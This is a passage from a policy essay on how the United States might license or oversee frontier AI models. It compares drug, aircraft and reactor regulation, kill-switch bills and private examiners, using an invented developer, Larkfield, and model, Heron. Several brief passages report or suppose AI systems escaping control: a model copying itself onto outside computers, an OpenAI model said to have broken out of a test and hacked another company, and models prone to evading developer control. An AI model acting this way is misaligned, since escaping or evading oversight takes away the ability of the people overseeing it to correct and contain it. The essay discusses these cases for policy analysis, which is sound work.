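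If powerful models will be widely available whatever one government does, resilience has a large advantage over controlling a few companies. But resilience takes time to build, and controlling those companies can provide that time. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to everyone without warning would probably have been legal and might have done serious harm. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, but a less careful company might not have. Kapoor and colleagues themselves accept that slowing change can buy valuable time.

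Some harms are also much easier to repair than others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a country facing a new virus may need months to make and distribute a vaccine. Much of the work of resilience also falls to government agencies such as CISA, which has lost many of its staff. The argument does not rule out an agency, and good early warnings from one would make resilience easier.

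### Tools that miss their target

Even someone who wants AI regulated may doubt the usual ways of doing it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard et al., 2024) examined four popular tools: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It found that proposals tend to go wrong in two ways. A rule may not advance its own goal (vertical misalignment), or it may advance one goal at the expense of another (horizontal misalignment).

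A rule can miss its goal. Suppose Congress fears that Heron will help hackers and makes Larkfield register it. Officials would then know that Heron exists, but not whether it can break into a bank's computers. An audit rule may do no better if, like the White House accord, it sets a deadline only for hiring the auditor. Conflicts between goals are just as common. An auditor needs to know applicants' race to check whether a hiring system treats racial groups alike, but a privacy rule may discourage the company from collecting that information. Strict licensing may stop a careless developer and also keep out a small, careful one. Guha and colleagues suggest that a reform not specific to AI is sometimes the better remedy.

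Winter and Bullock give two examples of how quickly a rule can become outdated. Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. California's strict AI bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

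These failures are better reasons to make a proposal's supporters state exactly which harm a tool would prevent, and how, than to have no agency. Many of the conflicts arise because lawmakers try to regulate all of AI for every purpose. A body that monitored a handful of frontier developers for two or three severe dangers would face fewer conflicts. An agency can also revise a definition faster than Congress can pass a new law. The alternatives have to pass the same test, and liability fails it when the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

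### Preparing to regulate

Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, agree with much of this criticism but still want government to do a great deal. In their essay *Radical Optionality: Governing Transformative AI Under Uncertainty* (LawAI, April 2026), they argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well later.

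The essay relies on four assumptions. The first is that AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. The others are that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, that a technology with major military uses will inevitably come under some government oversight, and that the institutions to govern it take years to build, so waiting for proof means starting too late. The essay does not defend the first assumption, and a reader who rejects it has much less reason to accept the rest.

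Their main proposals are:

- *Reporting.* Developers would send safety test results and security details to a federal office. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed, the authors estimate, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Independent auditors would come later.
- *Whistleblowers.* Employees could report a serious danger without fear of punishment even if nobody had broken a law. California's new protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks.
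- *Testing.* Congress would write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, into law and give it more money. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times its funding.
- *Staff.* The government would pay technical experts more and keep a "reserve corps" of outside specialists for emergencies.
- *Security.* The government would write voluntary standards to help companies protect their models' weights from theft.

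The "radical" part is the spending. The authors would accept a 95% chance that the money for a program is wasted, because the other 5% could matter enormously. A $1 billion program with those odds breaks even if success is worth $20 billion, which is small compared with the value of an industrial revolution. But the same reasoning would justify almost any program, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. The authors' real limit is that a measure must not slow innovation much.

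*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, disagrees with Cato on state law. It agrees that the federal government should eventually set the rules for frontier models, but it would not override state laws until a federal rule is ready to replace them. States have done most of the legislating so far. According to the report, California, New York and Illinois now have laws on transparency and incident reporting.

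Opponents of an agency object that a government given such powers will start to find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this danger but reply that reporting and testing are hard to abuse, and that Congress and the White House can restrain an overeager agency. They left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents, and they cite the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic as an illustration. The events of June partly support Winter and Bullock, because officials who lacked a suitable procedure resorted to export controls. But the pressure came from the administration itself, so White House supervision would have been a poor safeguard.

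Supporters of licensing have the opposite worry, that a government that has only prepared may act too late, because a licensing office also takes years to build. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. Congress could decide now, for example, that Larkfield will need a license once any model can break into a well-defended power grid without human help. That would spare companies the burden until the danger was real. Somebody would still have to choose the test and the passing score in advance, without knowing which danger will arrive first.

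## An agency that licenses AI models

A licensing law would require a developer to get the government's approval before releasing a model, even if nothing had gone wrong. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, calls this approval regulation. A firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The United States regulates medicines and airliners this way. If the regulator does nothing, the product stays off the market, whereas most new software can be sold unless a regulator intervenes.

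### From application to license

Suppose Congress has passed such a law and Larkfield, the invented developer, wants to release its model Heron. The law has to state who must apply for a license. Most proposals use a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the rules apply. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover Heron, which took 2 × 10^27 to train, but not a small model that a hospital trains to read X-rays. The developer is usually the applicant because it holds the weights and the test results, but a law can also require licenses for the data center or for companies that build products on Heron.

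The stage at which a license is required matters just as much. If Larkfield needs one only for release, it can finish Heron, test it, file the results and wait. If it needs one for training, Heron can't be tested yet, so the agency has to judge how well the company guards its computers, how it plans to test the model, and what it expects the model to be able to do. *Certified Safe* recommends a check between these two points, with testers estimating the model's abilities at intervals during training and comparing them with the developer's forecast. If Heron were already far better at hacking than Larkfield had forecast, the agency could halt training before the company spent the rest of its money.

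The main document in the application could be Larkfield's safety case for Heron. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms in the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Larkfield's might start from the narrow claim that Heron, sold as an online service with its safeguards on, will not give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. Larkfield could argue that Heron isn't capable of giving such help, and show that amateurs who used it did no better in a trial than amateurs with a search engine. Or Larkfield could admit that Heron is capable and argue that the safeguards hold, with records of experts who spent weeks trying to get around them. For the second argument, Larkfield would also need evidence that nobody can steal the model's weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

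A reviewer would look for the weakest step in the argument. Evidence about amateurs, for instance, is a poor basis for judging what Heron could do for a trained biologist. Other dangers need separate arguments. One is that a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers, which Altman proposed testing for at the 2023 Senate hearing. The AI Now Institute quotes his proposal in its study of an "FDA for AI."

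Under a license, Larkfield bears the burden of proof and has to persuade the agency that Heron is safe, whereas under ordinary law somebody would have to show that Heron was dangerous in order to stop it. The outcome is the same when the evidence is clear, but when it is unclear, Heron goes on sale under ordinary law and not under licensing. Tests of frontier models often leave room for doubt, so the burden of proof could decide more cases than the written safety standard does.

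A license would come with conditions. The agency might allow Heron as an online service but forbid Larkfield to publish the model's weights, limit its hacking abilities to vetted customers for three months, and require a report of any serious incident within 72 hours. Because developers retrain their models often, the agency would also have to decide which changes to Heron need a new application. The rule would need to catch dangerous updates without delaying every small fix.

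An agency also needs a way to revoke licenses. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) describes a range of penalties that financial regulators already use, from publicizing a company's violation to fining it or revoking its authorization. American administrative law normally requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before revoking a license, with exceptions for willful violations and threats to public health or safety. Larkfield would therefore usually learn what it had done wrong and be able to respond. Anthropic had no such protection in June, when a letter that gave no reasons led it to shut off two models in one evening.

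### What each proposal would license

Anderljung and colleagues would require a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially another to develop one. They give three reasons for the second license. A thief could steal a model before its release. Companies use models internally and show them to hired testers long before launch, so no clear line separates development from deployment. A company might also never release a model and instead use it to create other products. Licensing this early has precedents in the United States. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it flies, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, submit their staff to security checks and admit inspectors. A development license could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each training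 run.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other rules looked inadequate, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They wanted the government to invest first in safety standards and in tests that put them into practice. The danger has grown since then. Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of software flaws, and in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company. Safety standards have not kept up, so a new licensing office would have to write many of its own criteria.

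The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a proposal from Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, is narrower. It would cover future models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or intended for work in biological or chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A developer would notify the government before training and follow security rules, but would need permission only to release the model. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would check who their big customers are and report them. Licenses would come in tiers, so that a low-risk model could be released as a free download and a riskier one only to vetted customers.

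The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. This limit would keep the agency from becoming a censor or a general judge of AI. It would also let a model prone to evading its developer's control get a license if those safeguards were sufficient.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* goes much further. ControlAI campaigns against the risk that AI will cause human extinction, and it proposes three licenses:

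- *Training.* A developer needs permission for any run above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the senators' threshold. It must submit plans for limiting risks and for shutting the system down.
- *Computing.* Any data center or cloud provider above 10^17 operations a second needs a license, must track its hardware and must verify its customers.
- *Applications.* A company that builds on a licensed model must declare the purpose and the sector. Approval is automatic if the application closely resembles one that already has a license and adds no significant new ability.

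The second threshold is low. A leading AI chip of 2023 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so a hundred of them would reach it. Larkfield's data center exceeds the threshold ten thousand times over, but many universities and ordinary businesses also have equipment that would exceed it.

ControlAI would also ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems, even if the models fall below the thresholds. Larkfield would break the second ban during the three months when Heron helps design its successor. A company can get a license by proving what the agency requires, but no safety case would exempt it from these bans. A reader who finds licensing reasonable might still reject the bans, which amount to a halt on the most advanced research.

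The newest proposal is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he presented in a December 3, 2026 press release (Targeted News Service) as the center of a package on frontier development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalize the clearance that the Trump administration now practices informally. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the regime but rely on private examiners for the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff had already praised the idea of independent monitors working within AI companies and argued that the law should require all of the companies to have them.

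The bill leaves stronger state laws in place. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would have overridden state AI laws while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

| Proposal | What needs permission | Which models | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide deployment, and perhaps development | Frontier models, once the risk is high enough | Left open |
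| *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* | Release; training needs only notice | Above 10^26 operations, plus a test of purpose | One of four possible bodies |
| ControlAI | Training, large-scale computing and each application | Above 10^25 operations; some bans apply to all | An independent commission |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Advanced models | A regulator in Commerce, using private examiners |

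The senators' framework lists four options for the licensing body. The first is a committee of several departments, modeled on the one that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It would bring together experts on germs, weapons and computers, but a committee can be slow to settle who is responsible. The second is the Commerce Department, which already has NIST and the office that controls exports. The third is the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, owns some of the world's largest computers and has long experience with nuclear secrets. The fourth is a new agency, on the ground that frontier models fit badly into any existing one. ControlAI prefers an independent commission outside Commerce but would accept several of the other options. It rules out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would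 make it hard for them to work with American companies.

### A shutdown order without a license

Congress could also let companies release models without government approval but give the government a way to stop a model in an emergency. On July 23, 2026, days after the OpenAI model's escape, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to do this. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to turn them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a restriction in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

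This approach does not delay safe models. Larkfield could launch Heron the day it was ready, and the government would not have to judge in advance whether it was dangerous. But a shutdown order works only if somebody notices the emergency while it can still be stopped. An attacker who has used Heron to steal a bank's records keeps them after the shutdown, and an order to Larkfield does not shut down a stolen copy of the model.

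The penalties may also be too small. A company would pay up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. If Larkfield earned $50 million a day from Heron, defying the government would cost it less than obeying, at least until a court stepped in. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill switch bill in the Senate in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote.

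Most licensing agencies also have emergency powers. Industries that these agencies have regulated for decades make it easier to judge how well they have used both powers.

### Drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual model for an AI licensing agency. It gained its powers mostly after disasters. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1960 FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She could delay approval without proving that the drug was harmful, and because she found the company's evidence inadequate, she kept asking for more. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove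 that their drugs worked.

A company now files its plans with the FDA and waits 30 days before it first gives a new drug to people. It then runs trials that usually grow from a few dozen participants to hundreds or thousands. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within about ten months of accepting it. The system produces knowledge that would not otherwise exist, because few companies would choose to pay for a large trial that might cause their own product to fail.

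The FDA has also approved harmful products and delayed useful ones. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it before its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Sexton (2026), writing for the center-left think tank Third Way, argues in *Check Before Launch* for mandatory vetting of frontier models, but concedes that the FDA can take years to act, and even decades if the rules are too strict. His example is a sunscreen ingredient that Americans got in 2026 after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a model's successor would often be ready before a ten-month review ended.

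The FDA's procedure would suit AI models poorly even if it were faster. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* that an AI regulator would struggle even to define the product. The pill sold in a pharmacy is the same as the one tested in the trial, but Larkfield keeps retraining Heron, and customers connect the model to tools that Larkfield has never seen. Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms and to risks that spread beyond the user. A trial of several thousand people will probably reveal that a drug gives one patient in 500 a stroke, but a trial of that size would not reveal that one customer in ten million would use Heron to attack a power grid.

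The AI Now Institute sees a major advantage in the FDA's approach, which requires companies to vet their products before releasing them to the public. But the institute warns that approval could become "check-box certification," draw attention away from laws that agencies can already enforce, and give the industry opportunities to capture the regulator. Funding the agency through industry fees creates one such opportunity. Drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992, and ControlAI would fund its proposed AI regulator the same way. Fees pay for more reviewers and faster decisions, but they also make the agency's budget depend on the companies it regulates.

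### Aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration approves an airliner's design, then the factory's production system, and then each aircraft. A few manufacturers know far more about the product than the FAA does, and a future AI agency would share this problem. The FAA responds by authorizing some of Boeing's own employees to check the company's designs on the government's behalf.

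The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can go wrong. Boeing gave the plane software that could push its nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor. An early safety assessment assumed that the software could move the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA engineers responsible did not learn of the change. The FAA certified the plane in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered the software, and 346 people died. In a settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

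The FAA's power to suspend also failed to prevent the second crash. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the plane three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

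Larkfield could easily repeat Boeing's mistake by filing a safety case for Heron and then giving the model a new ability before launch. To prevent this, the agency would have to approve one exact version of a model and have enough in-house experts to notice when the model no longer matched its safety case. Those experts are hard to hire, but Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without them is easier for industry to capture.

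Even so, Salvador has reason to count the FAA as a success. American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, though pilot training and accident investigation contributed to this along with certification. But the FAA has had two advantages that an AI agency would lack. Engineers know roughly how often a pump or a sensor fails, so the FAA can require that a failure that could destroy the aircraft be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate such a figure for Heron. Aviation also became safe because investigators learned from hundreds of crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. If the first serious AI accident is a pandemic, regulators may never get the chance to apply what they learn from it.

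### Reactor licensing

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics complained that it put promotion ahead of regulation, so Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, has a similar pair of duties today, which is an argument against giving it the power to license.

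The NRC traditionally issued one permit to build a reactor and a second license to run it, so a company could spend billions on a plant before learning whether it would be allowed to operate it. Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined license that settles most questions before construction. An AI agency would also have to choose when to decide. If it judged Larkfield before the company trained Heron, Larkfield would get an early answer, but one based on poor information. Waiting until Heron was ready for release would give the agency much better information, but by then Larkfield would have spent its money and would press hard for approval.

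Getting a reactor design approved became expensive. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing one application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted it for review in 2017 and certified the design in January 2023. That November, NuScale and its first customer, a group of utilities in Utah, canceled their project as its expected price rose. If licensing an AI model cost as much as NuScale's application, frontier developers could afford it but their small competitors could not.

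The safety record is excellent. Nobody outside a plant is known to have died from radiation in an accident at an American commercial reactor. But utilities ordered few new reactors after the 1970s, partly because of licensing and partly because of construction overruns, high interest rates and cheap gas. They burned more coal and gas instead, and the pollution deaths that Winter and Bullock attribute to this never counted against the regulator. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

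Reactor licensing is a better precedent for permits to build or run big data centers than for approving models. A reactor stays in one place, cannot be copied, and has an initial license that lasts 40 years. Heron shares none of these features, but the data center that trained it resembles a reactor because it is large, expensive, easy to find and hard to move.

### What a month's delay costs and what it could save

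All three agencies have had to trade one kind of mistake against another. They can approve something dangerous, or they can hold back something safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a review keeps Heron off the market for 30 days and that each day costs the public $100 million in useful work that Heron would have done. The delay costs $3 billion. Suppose also that the disaster the agency fears would do $1 trillion of damage. The review is worth its cost if the chance that it averts the disaster is greater than

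$3 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.003, or 0.3%.

The chance that the review averts the disaster is lower than the chance that Heron is dangerous, because the review also has to find the danger and Larkfield has to fix it. If Heron has a 1% chance of causing the disaster and the review would catch half of such cases, the chance of averting it is 0.5%. That is worth $5 billion, or $2 billion more than the delay costs. If a weaker agency would catch only a fifth of such cases, its review is worth $2 billion, or $1 billion less than the delay costs, even though Heron is just as dangerous.

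The same calculation helps to decide how long a review should last. Each extra day is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least another 0.01 percentage points. The agency should therefore start with the tests most likely to find a problem, and stop when another day of testing would probably find nothing. More examiners could also shorten reviews. Sexton wants Congress to raise CAISI's yearly budget from $15 million to at least $100 million. In this example, one day's delay costs $100 million, so a budget of that size would pay for itself if the added examiners shortened a single review by one day.

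The calculation depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Two well-informed people might put the chance of averting a disaster at 0.1% and 2%, and reach opposite conclusions. The $1 trillion figure is just as doubtful, because it assigns a dollar value to deaths and cannot represent human extinction, the danger that worries ControlAI most. If the loss is large enough, the formula justifies any delay, even a permanent one.

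The $100 million also excludes break-ins at hospitals and banks that are waiting for better defensive tools. If a foreign company releases an equally capable model in the meantime, attackers will use that one, and the review will have prevented little harm. Repeated delays may also change the industry, because a start-up that is nearly out of money may not survive a 30-day wait that Larkfield can. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulation can strengthen dominant companies, and suggest subsidies to help smaller ones comply.

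Other omitted factors strengthen the case for the agency. If Larkfield knows that an examiner will read its safety case, it has a reason to build Heron more carefully from the start, and the review then prevents dangers that the agency never records. To reduce the harm from delay, Sexton would also let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first and put a time limit on any decision to block one.

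The 30 days would provide no protection inside the company unless the license also covered internal deployment, because Larkfield's engineers would keep using Heron.

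## Private examiners under government supervision

Some proposals would license the examiners instead of the models, partly to cover internal deployment and partly to draw on experts whom governments struggle to hire. The government would set a goal, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low, and approve private organizations, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge whether each developer meets it. An IVO could examine the whole company, so it could follow a model from training through internal use to release.

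### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023. As Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, summarizes the idea, government sets the objectives and licensed private regulators compete on how best to achieve them. Suppose the objective is that no model may give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. One examiner might run trials with volunteers, and another might focus on breaking the model's safeguards. Larkfield would have to hire one of them, and the government would check that both methods work.

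Private examiners can offer higher salaries than the civil service. King expects them to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from AI safety institutes. Private examiners can also replace an outdated test quickly, while a government regulator may need months to change a rule. But the government still has to decide whether an examiner's methods are any good, which takes some of the same scarce experts.

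### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer could submit to a private body authorized by the government. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for damages under tort law, the law of civil injuries. Other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply. The government could authorize any number of bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

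The private body would examine companies rather than models. Ball argues that individual models are a poor unit for regulation because developers adjust them almost weekly and may one day train them continuously. Under his scheme, Larkfield would not need a new certificate for each version of Heron, but the examiner would review its research practices and internal models along with its products.

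Whether a company joins depends on how much the protection is worth to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that certification costs $15 million. Larkfield, which expects to pay $40 million a year in misuse lawsuits, would join, while a rival that expects to pay only $5 million would not. The offer therefore appeals most to companies whose models people misuse most, which is useful. But the victims lose the $40 million, so the public gains only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits did. If the private body were lax, Larkfield would still be protected, but the public would have neither effective certification nor the threat of lawsuits. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes measures against it, including government oversight of the private bodies.

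### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Unlike Ball's scheme, it would make private examination compulsory. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They would undergo audits twice a year, according to *A view from DC*, an analysis from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. CAISI would leave NIST, license the examiners and receive $100 million a year.

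The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that these would include a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the provision. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the federal half of the draft the best framework yet proposed, but thought the draft as a whole was "net-negative" because of its effect on state laws. He also criticized its enforcement provisions because CAISI could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations.

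The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on July 23, is narrower. It sorts companies into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents within 72 hours. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that the company follows it. Only the top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period, must retain an IVO, which judges whether the framework itself is good enough.

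Suppose that Larkfield is in the top tier and hires an IVO called Ashby. The process would run as follows.

1. *Ashby gets a license.* It submits its tests, methods and staff qualifications to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary must find that Ashby is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
2. *Larkfield gives it access.* Ashby can see unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems, including those that run Heron internally.
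3. *Ashby reports at least every six months.* The report goes to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same moment, which makes it harder for Larkfield to bury bad news.
4. *Larkfield responds.* It has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommendations. Ashby then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the Under Secretary receives the opinion too.
5. *Ashby raises the alarm if necessary.* If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

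The Secretary could then suspend or restrict Heron's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Larkfield could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, officials would have struggled to use an export letter against Claude Fable 5 on those grounds, although they might have claimed different ones.

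Ashby would judge Larkfield against a loose standard. Under the bill, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the previous section's example, Heron did $100 million of useful work a day, or $36.5 billion a year, and the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion. On those figures, Heron would pass with any yearly chance of disaster below 3.65%. Many people would find a 3% chance unacceptable, especially since the benefits and the harm may fall on different people. Two honest examiners could also reach opposite conclusions, because neither can measure the benefits or the risk precisely.

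The July bill only partly closes the gap that Bullock found. Larkfield would face fines of up to $1 million a day for denying Ashby access or failing to answer a report, but the bill sets no separate fine for answering a report and then changing little. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so its effect would depend heavily on those rules.

King supports the bill but points out two gaps in its coverage. A company could spend far more than $10 billion on AI and still escape the top tier because it has nothing to sell yet. And the Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it as algorithms improve. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

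Trahan later revised the bill without Obernolte. He has not formally joined the new version, but she says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three major frontier bills before Congress in December. The table compares the three versions.

| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of the examiners | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | A new regulator in Commerce |
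| Power to block a model | No clear power | Temporary emergency orders | Power to block dangerous models |
| Binding standards | Rules for audits and company disclosures | Minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks | No binding federal safety standards |
| State laws | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

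The largest change concerns state laws. In June the sponsors offered federal oversight in exchange for broad limits on the states, but by December Trahan was offering the oversight with no limits on stronger state laws. That removes the main objection of the draft's critics, but also the main reason for Republicans like Obernolte, who had long wanted to override state AI laws, to support it. The revision includes the power to block models, which was absent in June. Without binding standards, though, much would depend on a private examiner's opinion of what is safe enough.

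### A FINRA for frontier AI

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body for the AI industry. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine brokers or expel them from the business.

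Under the proposal, developers would submit a frontier model up to 30 days before release, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). The body would then test the model for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

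Larkfield could withdraw from a review that was going badly during the voluntary phase, but once reviews became compulsory, the body would hold something close to a licensing power, particularly if a model also had to pass its tests. The timing of the change therefore matters a great deal. It is meant to come "once it has proved itself", and someone would have to decide when that has happened. Companies that found the voluntary phase comfortable would have a reason to prolong it.

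A single body has a large advantage over competing IVOs because Larkfield could not shop around for an easier examiner. FINRA can risk offending almost any of the firms it oversees because there are more than 3,000 of them, but a frontier AI body might depend on five or six companies for its whole budget. FINRA's rules require public representatives on its board to outnumber industry representatives. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this protection can weaken as the public members acquire conflicts of interest.

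FINRA's record is mixed. Between 2003 and 2005, several sources warned its predecessor that certificates of deposit sold by the financier Allen Stanford might be fraudulent. The fraud continued until 2009 and cost investors billions of dollars. Examiners had been unsure whether they had authority over the certificates. An AI body might hesitate for the same reason over a model that a company uses internally and never sells.

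The body would also hold information that stockbrokers' examiners never see. A finding that Heron could break into military networks, for example, would be a national security secret. Nguyen and colleagues argue that access to every company's unreleased models would make the body one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They want its designers to decide from the start which results to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify.

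### OpenAI's division of labor

OpenAI proposed dividing oversight between the government and private examiners in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on June 2, 2026. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, it would test the most capable models before public release. Between releases, private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers' internal deployment, security, and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A separate auditor would check each year that the company follows its own safety framework.

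This arrangement makes sense because a test at release shows what one model can do, while companies use AI internally to build better AI all year. Government testers can also use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that private assessors may not have.

But under the blueprint, CAISI could only recommend changes, not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. The blueprint relies on publicity and on penalties for breaking disclosure and safety rules, rather than on the revocable licenses Altman proposed in 2023, so a developer willing to endure bad publicity could release a model that CAISI considered dangerous.

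The blueprint would override state laws on the same frontier risks, as the July FRONTIER Act would. Unlike Ball, it opposes "blanket safe harbors" that would free developers from liability for severe harm.

### Who pays the examiner

In the July bill, Larkfield chooses Ashby and presumably pays it. If Ashby is strict, Larkfield can hire someone else when the contract ends. King argues that competition will reward good examiners because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer that wants a quick and cheap review may also want one that finds little. Bullock makes this argument about Illinois's audit law, under which AI companies pay their auditors. He expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, with only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit to restrain them. The same concern applies to the auditors that companies promised to hire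 under the White House accord.

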